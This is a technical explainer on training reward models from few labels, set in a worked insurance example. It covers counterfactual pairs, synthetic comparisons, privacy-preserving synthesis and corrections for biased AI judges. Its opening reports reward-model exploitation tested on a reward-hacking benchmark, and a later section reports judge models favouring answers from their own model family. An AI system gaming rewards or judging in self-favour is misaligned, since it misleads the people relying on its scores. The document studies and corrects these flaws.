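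He and colleagues then tried to remove such biases. They made *counterfactual pairs* by taking public comparisons and rewriting the rejected answer to include one of the attractive but unwanted properties, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They trained each of three reward models on 528 to 811 of these pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary comparisons. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, and includes models trained on the same total number of comparisons, all of them ordinary.

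| Reward model | Before | Ordinary comparisons only | Half counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary comparisons produced more than half of each improvement. The counterfactual pairs added 3.0, 2.5 and 0.4 points, so they helped the strongest model least. On a second bias test, they added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points over ordinary comparisons. General ability, measured on a separate benchmark, rose by 1.7 points for the first model and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 points for the other two.

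The method depends on someone deciding which properties are undesirable. He and colleagues left most of these decisions to language models, which also wrote and checked the pairs, so the models' mistakes could enter the training data. A general-purpose filter might well treat repeating the customer's details as a trick, even though the insurer wants the claim number in every letter. The head of claims should therefore approve the list of properties before anyone trains on the pairs.

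### When the preference itself does harm

Ensembles, drift limits and counterfactual pairs all help a reward model match the organisation's preferences. If the insurer prefers not to mention hotel cover, these methods make the model withhold that information more reliably. Gao and colleagues name a related problem as the main limitation of their work, since their simulation could not capture how labels can differ from what people intend.

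The base reward model can provide a rough check on the adapted model, because its preferences come from the public. The insurer could run both models on 200 old enquiries and pick out those where the base model scores the adapted model's top answer far below its own top answer. Many of these differences will reflect preferences the firm can defend, such as refusing to guess a payout. A consumer adviser with the policy in hand should read the rest and judge whether a customer who relied on the answer would lose money or miss a deadline.

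The adviser won't find every problem this way, since the public may not know about hotel cover either, and the base model may score an answer that omits it just as highly. The insurer should also ask her to list what a customer in each common situation needs to know. If she finds that the official policy leaves customers worse off, the decision goes back to the policy's owner.

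## How synthetic comparisons are made and what they add

The insurer's staff have labelled 300 comparisons, and a language model could write thousands more overnight. A *synthetic comparison* is one whose answers, label or both come from a model or a rule. The information in it may come from another model's general judgement, from criteria and documents that the insurer supplies, or only from the labels and models that the insurer already has. How much a reward model can learn about the insurer's preferences depends on that source.

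### Labels from an outside judge

The simplest method replaces only the human labeller. A developer collects prompts, generates two answers to each with a language model, and has a judge model pick the better one, usually after showing it a few worked examples. The reward model is then trained on these choices as it would be on human ones. Researchers call the whole process, including the later training of the policy model, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

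In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback could match human feedback for training models to summarise, as cited by Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, later tested the labels themselves by adding judge labels to three existing datasets of about 15,000, 34,000 and 92,500 comparisons and training three Gemini and PaLM reward models on each mixture. All nine resulting models were less accurate than those trained on the original labels alone, by 0.8 to 6.3 points.

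Accuracy here means agreement with each dataset's own labels, and a reward model can score poorly on it and still choose good answers. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that a reward model trained on judge labels did well at picking the best of 64 summaries. The insurer's problem is different, because a judge without instructions applies general preferences that the base reward model already has. If the judge's prompt includes the claims rubric, the labels also include information from the head of claims.

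### Answers written to be better or worse

Shen and colleagues' own method decides the label before the second answer exists:

1. A language model writes one answer to the prompt.
2. The developer decides whether the other answer should be better or worse.
3. The model rewrites the first answer to fit, following a written list of aspects such as completeness and factual accuracy.
4. A judge model compares the two, and the developer drops the pair if the verdict differs from the intended label.

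The last step, which is optional, removed about a quarter of the pairs. The method relies on language models being better at making an answer worse in a specified way than at comparing two finished answers on several criteria at once. Its drawback is that the rewritten answers may differ from those the policy model would normally give.

The insurer could have a model add an estimate of £3,000 to £5,000 to answer A from the flood comparison, changing nothing else. It could also have the model replace "may be covered" with "is covered". Each such pair isolates one rule, which real comparisons seldom do.

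The table gives results for the smallest Gemini reward model. GPT-4, not people, supplied the original labels for general chat.

| Training data | Question answering | General chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Plus judge labels | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| Plus *RMBoost* pairs | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |
| Plus *RMBoost* pairs, no named aspects | 63.7% | 88.3% | 75.8% |
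| Plus *RMBoost* pairs built on existing good answers | 68.8% | 89.5% | 79.3% |

Without the named aspects, the synthetic pairs added nothing on question answering. Much of the useful information therefore seems to have come from whoever listed those aspects. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the prompt's author knows every criterion that matters.

Nearly all of these accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 test comparisons. The 95% interval for question-answering accuracy would then be about ±6 points, which is more than the 4.3-point gain. The direction of the gain is more certain than its size, because *RMBoost* pairs raised accuracy in all nine combinations of reward model and dataset, by 0.8 to 10.5 points.

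Training on *RMBoost* pairs alone gave lower accuracy than training on the original labels in all nine cases. The mixtures were usually 30% to 50% synthetic. In a small trial, a mixture with seven synthetic comparisons for each original one made the reward model worse. An insurer with 150 labels may need a different ratio from a developer with 15,000, and can choose it by cross-validation.

In the last row, the preferred answer came from the existing dataset, and the language model wrote only the worse one. This method suits an insurer with thousands of old staff replies, once someone has checked that the replies follow current policy. But if staff wrote every preferred answer and a language model wrote every rejected one, the reward model might learn only to recognise the writer. The insurer should also include pairs in which the language model improves a poor reply.

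The method is cheap. Generating the question-answering data with GPT-4 cost about $41 at April 2024 prices. Staff would need about 750 hours to label 15,000 comparisons at three minutes each.

### Rules and documents from the organisation

Staff can also write rules that label pairs automatically. Each rule votes for one answer or abstains, and a *label model* combines the votes. This approach is a form of *weak supervision*, which means training on labels known to be unreliable. If the rules make independent mistakes and rule $i$ is right with probability $q_i$, the combined odds are

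$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ is better})}{P(B \text{ is better})} = \sum_i v_i \log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i},$$

where $v_i$ is +1 for a vote for A, −1 for a vote for B and 0 for an abstention. Suppose the rule "prefer the answer that quotes the clause" is right 85% of the time and "prefer the shorter answer" is right 60% of the time. If the first votes for A and the second for B, the log-odds are 1.73 − 0.41 = 1.33, and A is better with probability 79%. The insurer can estimate each rule's accuracy from its 150 training labels.

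Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote rules that label pairs using general properties, including length, reading ease, variety of vocabulary, sentiment and offensive words. On HH-RLHF, the public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the length rule labelled 89% of pairs, and 52% of those labels were right. The most accurate rule, based on offensive words, was right 60% of the time but labelled only 1.3% of pairs. Combining such rules helps little, since a majority of five independent rules that are each right 53% of the time is right 56% of the time. On MT-Bench, a smaller dataset labelled mostly by graduate students with relevant expertise, the length rule was right 70% of the time.

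In the three larger datasets, 1% to 10% of the data kept its original labels and the rest was relabelled using the rules. Training on both sets of labels improved the reward models significantly when the originally labelled set was small, and the benefit shrank as that set grew. This trend favours a firm with few labels, although 1% of HH-RLHF is still about 1,700 comparisons.

A rule that favours longer answers also teaches the reward model to favour length. The insurer's rules would come from its policy instead. For example, a short program can vote against any answer containing a sum of money that isn't in the customer's policy. The insurer could use that program directly when scoring answers, but the program would miss "should come to around four grand". A reward model trained on the program's votes against thousands of clearer guesses might recognise that phrase as a guess too.

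Documents can serve the same purpose as rules. *ABC Align* (2024) describes how an Australian broadcaster used its own documents to guide how training data was generated. The project used 897 samples, close to the number an insurer could manage. However, it aligned the language model itself, so it doesn't show how accurately a reward model would learn an organisation's preferences from such data.

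The insurer could give a language model one page of the claims manual at a time and have it write a customer's question, an answer that follows the page, and an answer that breaks it in a way a hurried employee might. These comparisons would cover written rules missing from the 300 labelled ones, but not the staff's unwritten judgement, and they would repeat any mistake in the manual.

### Labels from the current reward model

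A reward model can also label new pairs of answers to train its successor. The simplest method draws two answers to a prompt and records which one the current model scores higher. Pace and colleagues instead draw 64 answers and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring, a method they call *West-of-N*. They add these pairs to the human comparisons in equal numbers and train a new reward model on the mixture.

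They tested both versions on summaries, starting from half of a dataset of about 64,000 human comparisons. The new reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, and the last column shows how often that summary beat a single ordinary one. A separate model, trained on held-out human labels, picked the winner.

| Pairs added to the human labels | Accuracy on human labels | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
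| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random answers | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best answer and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst answers | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Two random answers are often close in quality, so the current model mislabels many pairs, and a new model trained on those labels learns the mistakes. The best and worst of 64 answers usually differ a lot in quality. Pace and colleagues prove that if the current model's preference probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the truth for every pair, the chance of a correct label approaches a value of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as the number of answers grows. The proof also assumes that, for at least one pair of possible answers, people would be certain which is better.

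The bound doesn't help the insurer if the labeller is the base reward model. In the flood comparison, that model gives answer A a 31% chance of being preferred. If the staff would choose A 90% of the time, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.59 and the bound is negative. Sampling many answers then makes the problem worse. Suppose again that one draft in five contains a guessed payout and that the base model always ranks such a draft highest. Almost every set of 64 drafts contains at least one, so nearly every synthetic comparison would have a guessed payout in its preferred answer. The insurer should therefore use the adapted model as the labeller, and discard drafts that break an absolute rule before ranking the rest.

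The gains in the original study were larger when the starting model was better. When Shen and colleagues ran West-of-N for comparison with their own method, it raised accuracy in three of the nine cases and lowered it in six. A model adapted on 150 comparisons will probably label the insurer's preferences less accurately than a model trained on 32,000 comparisons labels summaries. The insurer therefore shouldn't count on a gain.

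### Synthetic embeddings

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new comparisons without writing any text. Their method, LENS, trains a variational autoencoder on a language model's embeddings of the answers. One small network, the encoder, compresses an embedding of 4,096 numbers into a normal distribution over 16 numbers, and another, the decoder, turns 16 numbers back into an embedding. The training loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, keeps the distributions close to a standard normal, and pushes preferred and rejected answers moderately far apart.

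To make a new embedding, LENS takes the 16 numbers $z$ for an existing answer, adds a little random noise and decodes the result:

$$\hat{e} = g(z + \eta), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.01\,I).$$

The method keeps the variants that the autoencoder considers most likely. Each variant takes the label, preferred or rejected, of the answer it came from. The published formula even allows pairs whose answers belong to different prompts. A small network then learns to score embeddings by training on both the original and synthetic pairs.

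Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and expanded them up to eightfold. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers and had a strong public reward model score the choices. The table shows the average score.

| Method | 1,000 comparisons | Enlarged eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 |
| New text, training the whole reward model | 1.49 | 1.93 |
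| New text, training a small network on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Embeddings drawn from a fitted normal distribution | 1.43 | 0.94 |

If the scoring model's margins follow the Bradley–Terry model, a rise of 0.77 gives the new choice about a 68% chance of being preferred to the old one. LENS also beat text synthesis on summaries, where its score rose from 0.78 to 1.48. LENS took 0.4 hours on one processor, while generating and labelling text took 5.2 hours. The text methods gained less even though they had a better-informed labeller, a reward model trained on over 100,000 comparisons.

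With only 100 original comparisons, using synthetic data to make the dataset four times as large raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. With 1,000 real comparisons, the score was 1.43, so the synthetic data produced about a third of the gain from 900 more real labels.

A general reward model did the scoring, so these results show gains in general quality, not that LENS helps a reward model learn one organisation's preferences. The insurer's base reward model already captures most of that general quality. It may also have less to gain because it has already had a great deal of preference training, while the small network started with none.

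### The information argument

LENS uses only the existing labels and a language model. One can object that such data can't contain anything about the organisation that the labels lacked. Let $\theta$ be the firm's preferences, $D$ its labels, $M$ the models it already has and $S$ the synthetic data. If a procedure makes $S$ from $D$, $M$ and random noise alone, then

$$I(\theta;\, S \mid D, M) = 0.$$

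Here $I$ is mutual information, so the equation means that anyone who already has $D$ and $M$ can learn nothing more about $\theta$ from $S$.

Suppose two insurers start from the same models, and their staff give the same labels to the same 150 pairs. One insurer wants every answer to mention the right to complain and the other doesn't, but none of the pairs tests this. Apart from random variation, the procedure would generate the same synthetic data for both insurers, so neither reward model could learn from it which rule its insurer follows, however much data was generated.

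The equation follows from its premise, but several of the methods don't satisfy that premise because they use additional information. *RMBoost* uses a list of aspects, weak supervision uses rules, and document-based generation uses a manual. If staff read the synthetic pairs and delete the bad ones, their deletions are new labels. Real enquiries add information about what customers ask, but not about what the firm wants to tell them. A judge model adds outside knowledge, which may cover insurance in general but won't include this insurer's private rules. As far as the firm's preferences are concerned, the objection applies fully only to LENS and West-of-N.

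Synthetic comparisons can improve a reward model because ordinary training does not always extract everything the labels and models contain. The West-of-N experiment showed this using a scalar reward model and a labeller model that reads two answers side by side, both trained on the same human labels. The labeller reached 72.5% accuracy and the scalar model 70.9%. After training on the labeller's synthetic pairs, the scalar model also reached 72.5%, matching the labeller's accuracy but not exceeding it. The 1.6-point gain came from information already in the human labels.

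Tao and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to promise more. It compares error bounds with and without synthetic data. If the dataset grows from $N$ comparisons to $kN$, the ratio of the two bounds is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, N^{1/2-p}.$$

The first term treats all $kN$ pairs as independent. But if a claims handler mislabels a pair, its synthetic variants repeat the mistake. If 24 of 150 labels are wrong, enlarging the dataset eightfold gives 192 wrong labels in 1,200, and these errors don't average out. For a method with 8 effective dimensions, the error rate $\sqrt{8/n}$ therefore stays at 0.23, its value for $n = 150$, instead of falling to 0.08, its value for $n = 1{,}200$.

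The second term represents the error that the autoencoder adds. From their experiments, Tao and colleagues estimate that $p$ is 0.26, and their other constants give $\rho \approx 0.37$. For synthetic data to help when $k$ is large, this term must be below 1, which requires

$$N < (1/\rho)^{1/(1/2-p)} \approx 66.$$

The paper reverses this inequality and concludes that the method needs at least 66 comparisons. The corrected bound favours synthetic data only below 66 comparisons, because the autoencoder's error shrinks more slowly than ordinary sampling error as labels accumulate. With 150 comparisons, the second term tends to 1.22, and no value of $k$ brings the ratio below 1. A bound can be far from the actual error, and LENS did help with 1,000 or more comparisons, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

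### Smoothing the fit and covering new answers

Part of the explanation may be that noisy copies discourage extreme weights. Suppose a linear reward model has weights $w$ and gives a comparison the margin $m = w \cdot z$. If training uses many copies with noise of variance $s^2$ added to each number in $z$, the average loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|w\|^2.$$

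The extra term penalises large weights, most strongly for close pairs. The insurer could get much the same effect from the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ without generating any data.

That can't be all LENS does, since adding noise directly to the embeddings hardly helped. The autoencoder probably matters because it limits the variation to 16 directions in which real answers differ, which leaves far less to learn from the labels. The paper's baselines don't include a reward model trained on the 16 numbers themselves, or one with a well-chosen penalty, so it isn't clear that the synthetic pairs are needed. An insurer should try the penalty first, because it takes one line of code.

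If the insurer does try LENS, every variant of a comparison belongs in the same cross-validation group as the original, just as comparisons that share a prompt do. The insurer also has to train a separate autoencoder for each split, using only that split's training groups.

Synthetic comparisons can also cover answers that the human labels don't. The insurer's staff may have compared old letters, but in best-of-16 sampling the reward model will rank drafts from a new policy model. Pace and colleagues found that the human comparisons in their summary data contained answers their policy model was very unlikely to generate. West-of-N pairs came from the policy model, which may be why the best-of-64 win rate rose by 5.2 points while accuracy rose by only 1.6. In further rounds, with fresh pairs each time, the gain in accuracy on human labels shrank but the chosen summaries kept improving.

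This helps most when the labeller is accurate but slow. Suppose the insurer trusts a judge model to check drafts against five yes/no criteria from its rubric. With 16 drafts per customer question, that takes 80 judgements. The insurer could instead run the checks once on drafts for several thousand old enquiries, turn the results into comparisons and train the adapted reward model to reproduce them. The reward model would then score each new draft in a single pass. Training on these comparisons makes the rubric faster to apply but adds no information to it.

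### Sharing private comparisons in synthetic form

The insurer may want an outside company to train its model, but its comparisons contain customers' names, injuries and losses. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, generate a replacement dataset that limits what anyone can learn about a single original comparison. Their method, DPPrefSyn, satisfies *differential privacy*. For any two private datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one comparison, and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

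$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one comparison can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 1.65, apart from the allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is almost 3,000, which is weak protection.

The method has three stages, and the first two add random noise to hide individual comparisons.

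1. It embeds both answers in each private comparison, subtracts one embedding from the other, reduces the result to 20 numbers and sorts the comparisons into five groups.
2. It fits a linear reward model with 20 weights to each group.
3. For each prompt from a public dataset, a language model writes five answers. The method picks one of the five reward models at random, in proportion to the size of its group, and keeps the answers with the highest and lowest reward as a pair.

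No private text reaches the final dataset. Everything it carries about the private labels passes through the groups and their few weights.

Gao and Yang trained a small language model on the synthetic data and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred answers in each test set. The table gives the small model's win rates.

| Private dataset | Private comparisons | Synthetic data, no privacy noise | Synthetic data, ε = 0.5 |
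|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 14,167 | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 92,858 | 72.2% | 67.5% |

Privacy therefore lowered a trained chatbot's win rate by 2.5 to 4.7 points. The loss in a reward model's accuracy could be larger or smaller.

Even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, training on the synthetic data beat non-private training on the real comparisons, which gave 8.2%, 38.7% and 64.5%. Much of the gain probably comes from the language model that wrote the synthetic answers. When Gao and Yang trained a Qwen model on OpenAssistant data with $\varepsilon = 4$, it won 86.5% of comparisons if another Qwen model had written the answers and 51.7% if a Llama model had. Training it privately on the real data gave 54.9%. They report, however, that DPPrefSyn still did better when both approaches used the same answer generator.

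They also attacked the trained models to try to identify which private comparisons were used in training. On a scale where 50 is random guessing, the attack scored 70 against the Qwen model trained privately on real data and 51 against the one trained on synthetic data. It scored 51 even when DPPrefSyn added no privacy noise, so generating new text was enough to stop this attack. Other attacks might do better, which is why a mathematical guarantee is desirable.

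The privacy guarantee applies to each comparison rather than each customer, so a customer who appears in four comparisons gets protection equivalent to a four times larger $\varepsilon$. Gao and Yang set $\delta$ to one divided by the number of comparisons. A procedure that published one comparison at random would satisfy the definition with that $\delta$, so the insurer should insist on a much smaller value.

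The larger difficulty is that the insurer has only 150 comparisons. The noise needed to hide one record in an average is inversely proportional to the number of records, so it would be 94 times as large as with OpenAssistant's 14,167. DPPrefSyn also discards any group with less than a ninth of the data, here about 17 comparisons, which could remove an uncommon rule. With so few comparisons, the insurer would do better to have its staff rewrite each enquiry with an invented customer and changed details, then check that the label still holds. This offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, but it preserves the preferences that the outside company needs to see.

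## Bias in synthetic labels and its correction with human labels

Suppose a judge model applies the insurer's claims rubric to 10,000 pairs of drafts and agrees with the staff on 80% of them. Random errors in the other 20% would mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but the reward model will learn any mistake the judge makes repeatedly.

### Random and systematic errors

If random errors flip 20% of the labels, an answer that people would choose with probability $p$ wins with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$. A change in $p$ then has 60% of its normal effect on the labels. Information depends on the square of that effect (0.36), so for evenly matched pairs, 10,000 of these labels carry roughly as much information as 3,600 clean ones. For pairs where 90% of people would choose the same answer, the equivalent is about 1,700.

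Now suppose that the judge, like the public, prefers a definite figure and is right on only 30% of payout questions. These make up 15% of the pairs, so the judge can still be right on 80% of pairs overall if it gets 89% of the rest right. The insurer adds its 300 human labels, all correct, to the pool. Payout questions now have 1,545 labels, of which only 495, or 32%, are right (450 from the judge and 45 from the staff). A reward model trained on the pool will therefore learn to prefer guesses.

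More synthetic data does not help. With 100,000 judge labels, 30% of the payout labels are correct. Most payout labels would be correct only if the insurer used fewer than 750 judge labels in total. Because 81% of all labels in the pool are correct, a check on overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### Judges that favour related models

Some systematic errors affect judges in any field, such as a preference for answers from the judge's own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers that models from all four gave to 194 prompts. Each comparison was run with the answers in both orders, and no model judged its own answers.

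Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. Better answers can't explain this lift of 7.6 points, because every judge judged the same ones. The lift was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Yi and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading, because the result also depends on answer quality. That measure gives 16 points for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and about zero for Yi, whose answers were the weakest.

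Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and controlling for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

The bias varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. It found no family bias in Llama, whereas Awuni and colleagues found a small one.

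A judge can also favour a model trained on data generated by a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias with a score that averaged 19.3% when the model that generated the data derived from the judge and used the same instructions. The score was 8.9% for models of the same series and 2.8% for different series in the same family. An insurer that trains its chatbot with one judge should therefore not test it with a related judge.

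When both drafts in a pair come from the same model, a judge's preference for that model's family has little effect on which draft it chooses. The risk of bias is greater when the judge compares a staff letter with a model's draft, because the draft may be more familiar to it.

The order of the answers affected verdicts even more. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. These were compressed versions of 2024 models, and a newer judge may do better. The insurer can run each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but this discards any useful information in the judge's verdicts on those pairs.

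### Measuring the judge's error with human labels

The insurer can estimate its judge's bias by having the judge label the pairs that its staff have already labelled. Suppose the head of claims wants to know how often staff prefer the shorter of two answers. Staff chose the shorter answer in 60% of their 300 pairs. The judge chose it in 46% of the 10,000 pairs, and also in 46% of the staff's 300. On 51 of those 300, the staff chose the shorter answer and the judge chose the longer one. On nine, they did the reverse. The judge's estimated bias is the average difference, $(51-9)/300$, or 14 percentage points too low.

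Let $s_i$ be 1 if the staff chose the shorter answer in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g_i$ be the same for the judge. The corrected estimate is the judge's rate plus the average difference:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - g_i) = 0.46 + 0.14 = 0.60.$$

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Pooling all 10,300 labels would instead give 46.4%, with a 95% interval of about ±1 point, and the insurer would wrongly conclude that its staff slightly prefer longer answers.

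The correction removes the bias but adds little precision. The difference $s_i - g_i$ has a variance of $0.20 - 0.14^2 = 0.180$, not much lower than the staff labels' variance of 0.24. The corrected estimate has a variance of $0.180/300 + 0.248/10{,}000 = 0.00063$, about what 380 human labels alone would give.

The insurer can do better by giving the judge less weight. With a weight $\lambda$ on the judge's contribution, the estimate becomes

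$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar s + \lambda\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n),$$

where $\bar s$ is the staff's rate and $\bar g_N$ and $\bar g_n$ are the judge's rates on the large and small sets. Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only human labels, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the correction above. The best value is

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)\,(1+n/N)} = \frac{0.154}{0.248 \times 1.03} = 0.60,$$

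and the estimate is then as precise as one from about 490 human labels. Unlimited judge labels would raise the two figures only to about 400 and 500. A better judge would help far more. If it agreed with the staff on 95% of pairs and chose the shorter answer 58% of the time, even the untuned correction would make the 300 labels worth about 1,270.

These figures are much lower than the 3,600 for random errors, although the judge is right just as often. The earlier calculation assumed random errors at a known rate, whereas here the insurer has to learn about the errors from 300 human labels.

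Mistakes by the staff also limit the gain. If staff labels are right 84% of the time, the untuned correction could make 300 of them worth at most about 460, even if the judge always agreed with the head of claims. Her own rulings, or labels on which several staff agree, are therefore the most useful for measuring the judge's error.

### Correcting the training loss

The same correction works on a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If $\ell_i(s)$ is the loss on pair $i$ with label $s$, they minimise

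$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(g_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(g_i) - \ell_i(s_i)\big].$$

The first term trains on the judge's labels, and the second subtracts an estimate of the error they cause. The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the source of the judge's pairs would produce both answers in pair $i$, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled pairs would. It matters when the two sources differ. If the insurer picks the pairs its staff label at random from the judge's pool, every $w_i$ is 1.

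Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right).$$

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the set of possible policies, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, $\beta$ sets the drift penalty, and $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. The proof assumes that some policy in the set can express the true reward, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that probabilities and weights never fall below $\epsilon$. It also assumes that $\nu$ bounds the disagreement rate on every kind of pair, not just on average. The judge and people disagree on 70% of the insurer's payout questions, so the bound guarantees little benefit from using the judge there.

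The main experiments randomly flipped 40% of the labels in correctly labelled datasets and restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. One further test used a weak judge's real mistakes instead of random flips and treated a stronger model's labels as human labels. The table gives win rates, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task and source of errors | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected loss | All labels correct |
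|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, the correction closed 77% to 92% of the gap between training without it and training on fully correct labels. With the weak judge, it closed 60%, although that judge's overall error rate (38%) was about the same as the flip rate. The dialogue tests differ in other ways too, but the result fits the expectation that a judge's real errors are harder to correct than random ones.

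Two gaps in the experiments matter to an organisation with few labels. Xia and colleagues kept the human share at 20% throughout, which for the film reviews is 5,000 of the 25,000 training examples, and did not measure how performance changes with the number of human labels. They also did not train a model on the human labels alone, so their results show that correcting the judge's labels works better than using them uncorrected, but not that it works better than leaving them out.

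The paper also proposes a second method, which estimates how often people would prefer the trained policy's answers to the original policy's and doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. In a test on summaries, where the judge agreed with the stand-in for people 78% of the time, this correction raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%. Giving the human labels extra weight added more than the correction had, raising the win rate to 82.4%, compared with 84.3% for fully correct labels.

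*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same corrected loss on models that generate images. It used 1,250 pairs labelled by people and another 3,750 labelled by a judge model that agreed with people about 80% of the time. The table shows the results for two image generators on PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
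|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

A second result makes it doubtful that the corrected labels are as good as human ones, even though they appear to be. When Pham and colleagues replaced the judge with CLIP, a model that agreed with people only about half the time, the first generator still scored 21.90 with the correction. Labels no better than chance carry no information about what people want, so most of that gain must have another cause. On another dataset, the same generator did no better with 5,000 human labels than with 1,250, so that test could show little about whether corrected labels are as good as human ones.

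They also warn against correcting a judge with the labels it learned from. If the judge has memorised the staff's choices, $s_i - g_i$ is zero on every pair, so the correction is zero too. The same problem arises, less severely, if the insurer has revised its rubric to fit those labels or put them in the judge's prompt. The insurer can avoid this by cross-validation, measuring the judge's error on each group of labels with a version of the prompt based only on the other groups.

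### When the target is a reward model

Neither of these papers trains a separate reward model, but the formula carries over. The margin now comes from the reward model's scores instead of from the policy's probabilities. Let $m_i$ be the margin of the first answer in pair $i$ over the second, and let $s_i$ and $g_i$ now be 1 when the staff and the judge choose the first. Changing the label from 1 to 0 adds exactly $m_i$ to the Bradley–Terry loss. With every $w_i$ equal to 1, the corrected loss therefore simplifies to

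$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(g_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - s_i)\,m_i.$$

Pairs on which the judge and the staff agree cancel out of the second term. Each of the 60 disagreements contributes a gradient of size 1/300 that moves the margin towards the staff's choice, at least 33 times the gradient from any single judge label. Unlike the gradient of the ordinary loss, this one doesn't shrink as the margin grows. A LoRA adapter that can change those 60 margins separately could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely without learning anything about other pairs. To prevent this, the insurer should fit only a few weights or add a strong penalty on changes from the base reward model.

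A reward model that only ranks answers can also tolerate some bias in its labels. If staff would choose an answer 80% of the time and the judge would choose it 66% of the time, both rank it first. If staff would choose it only 60% of the time, the same 14-point bias lowers the judge's rate to 46% and reverses the ranking. Human labels are therefore most needed for close comparisons.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model the judge's bias directly while fitting a reward model. If $z$ is the difference between two answers' features, they assume that

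$$P_{\text{people}} = \sigma(w\cdot z), \qquad P_{\text{judge}} = \sigma(w\cdot z + a\cdot u),$$

where $u$ lists the features on which the judge may deviate and $a$ measures by how much. The method fits $w$ and $a$ together from both kinds of label. If the insurer's judge deviates only on payout guesses, its labels can still teach the reward model about brevity and quoting the clause, while the human labels determine the weight on guesses. But if $u$ contains every feature in $z$, the judge's labels reveal only the sum $w + a$ and nothing about $w$ itself. Someone has to know, or learn from earlier pairs, where the judge can be trusted.

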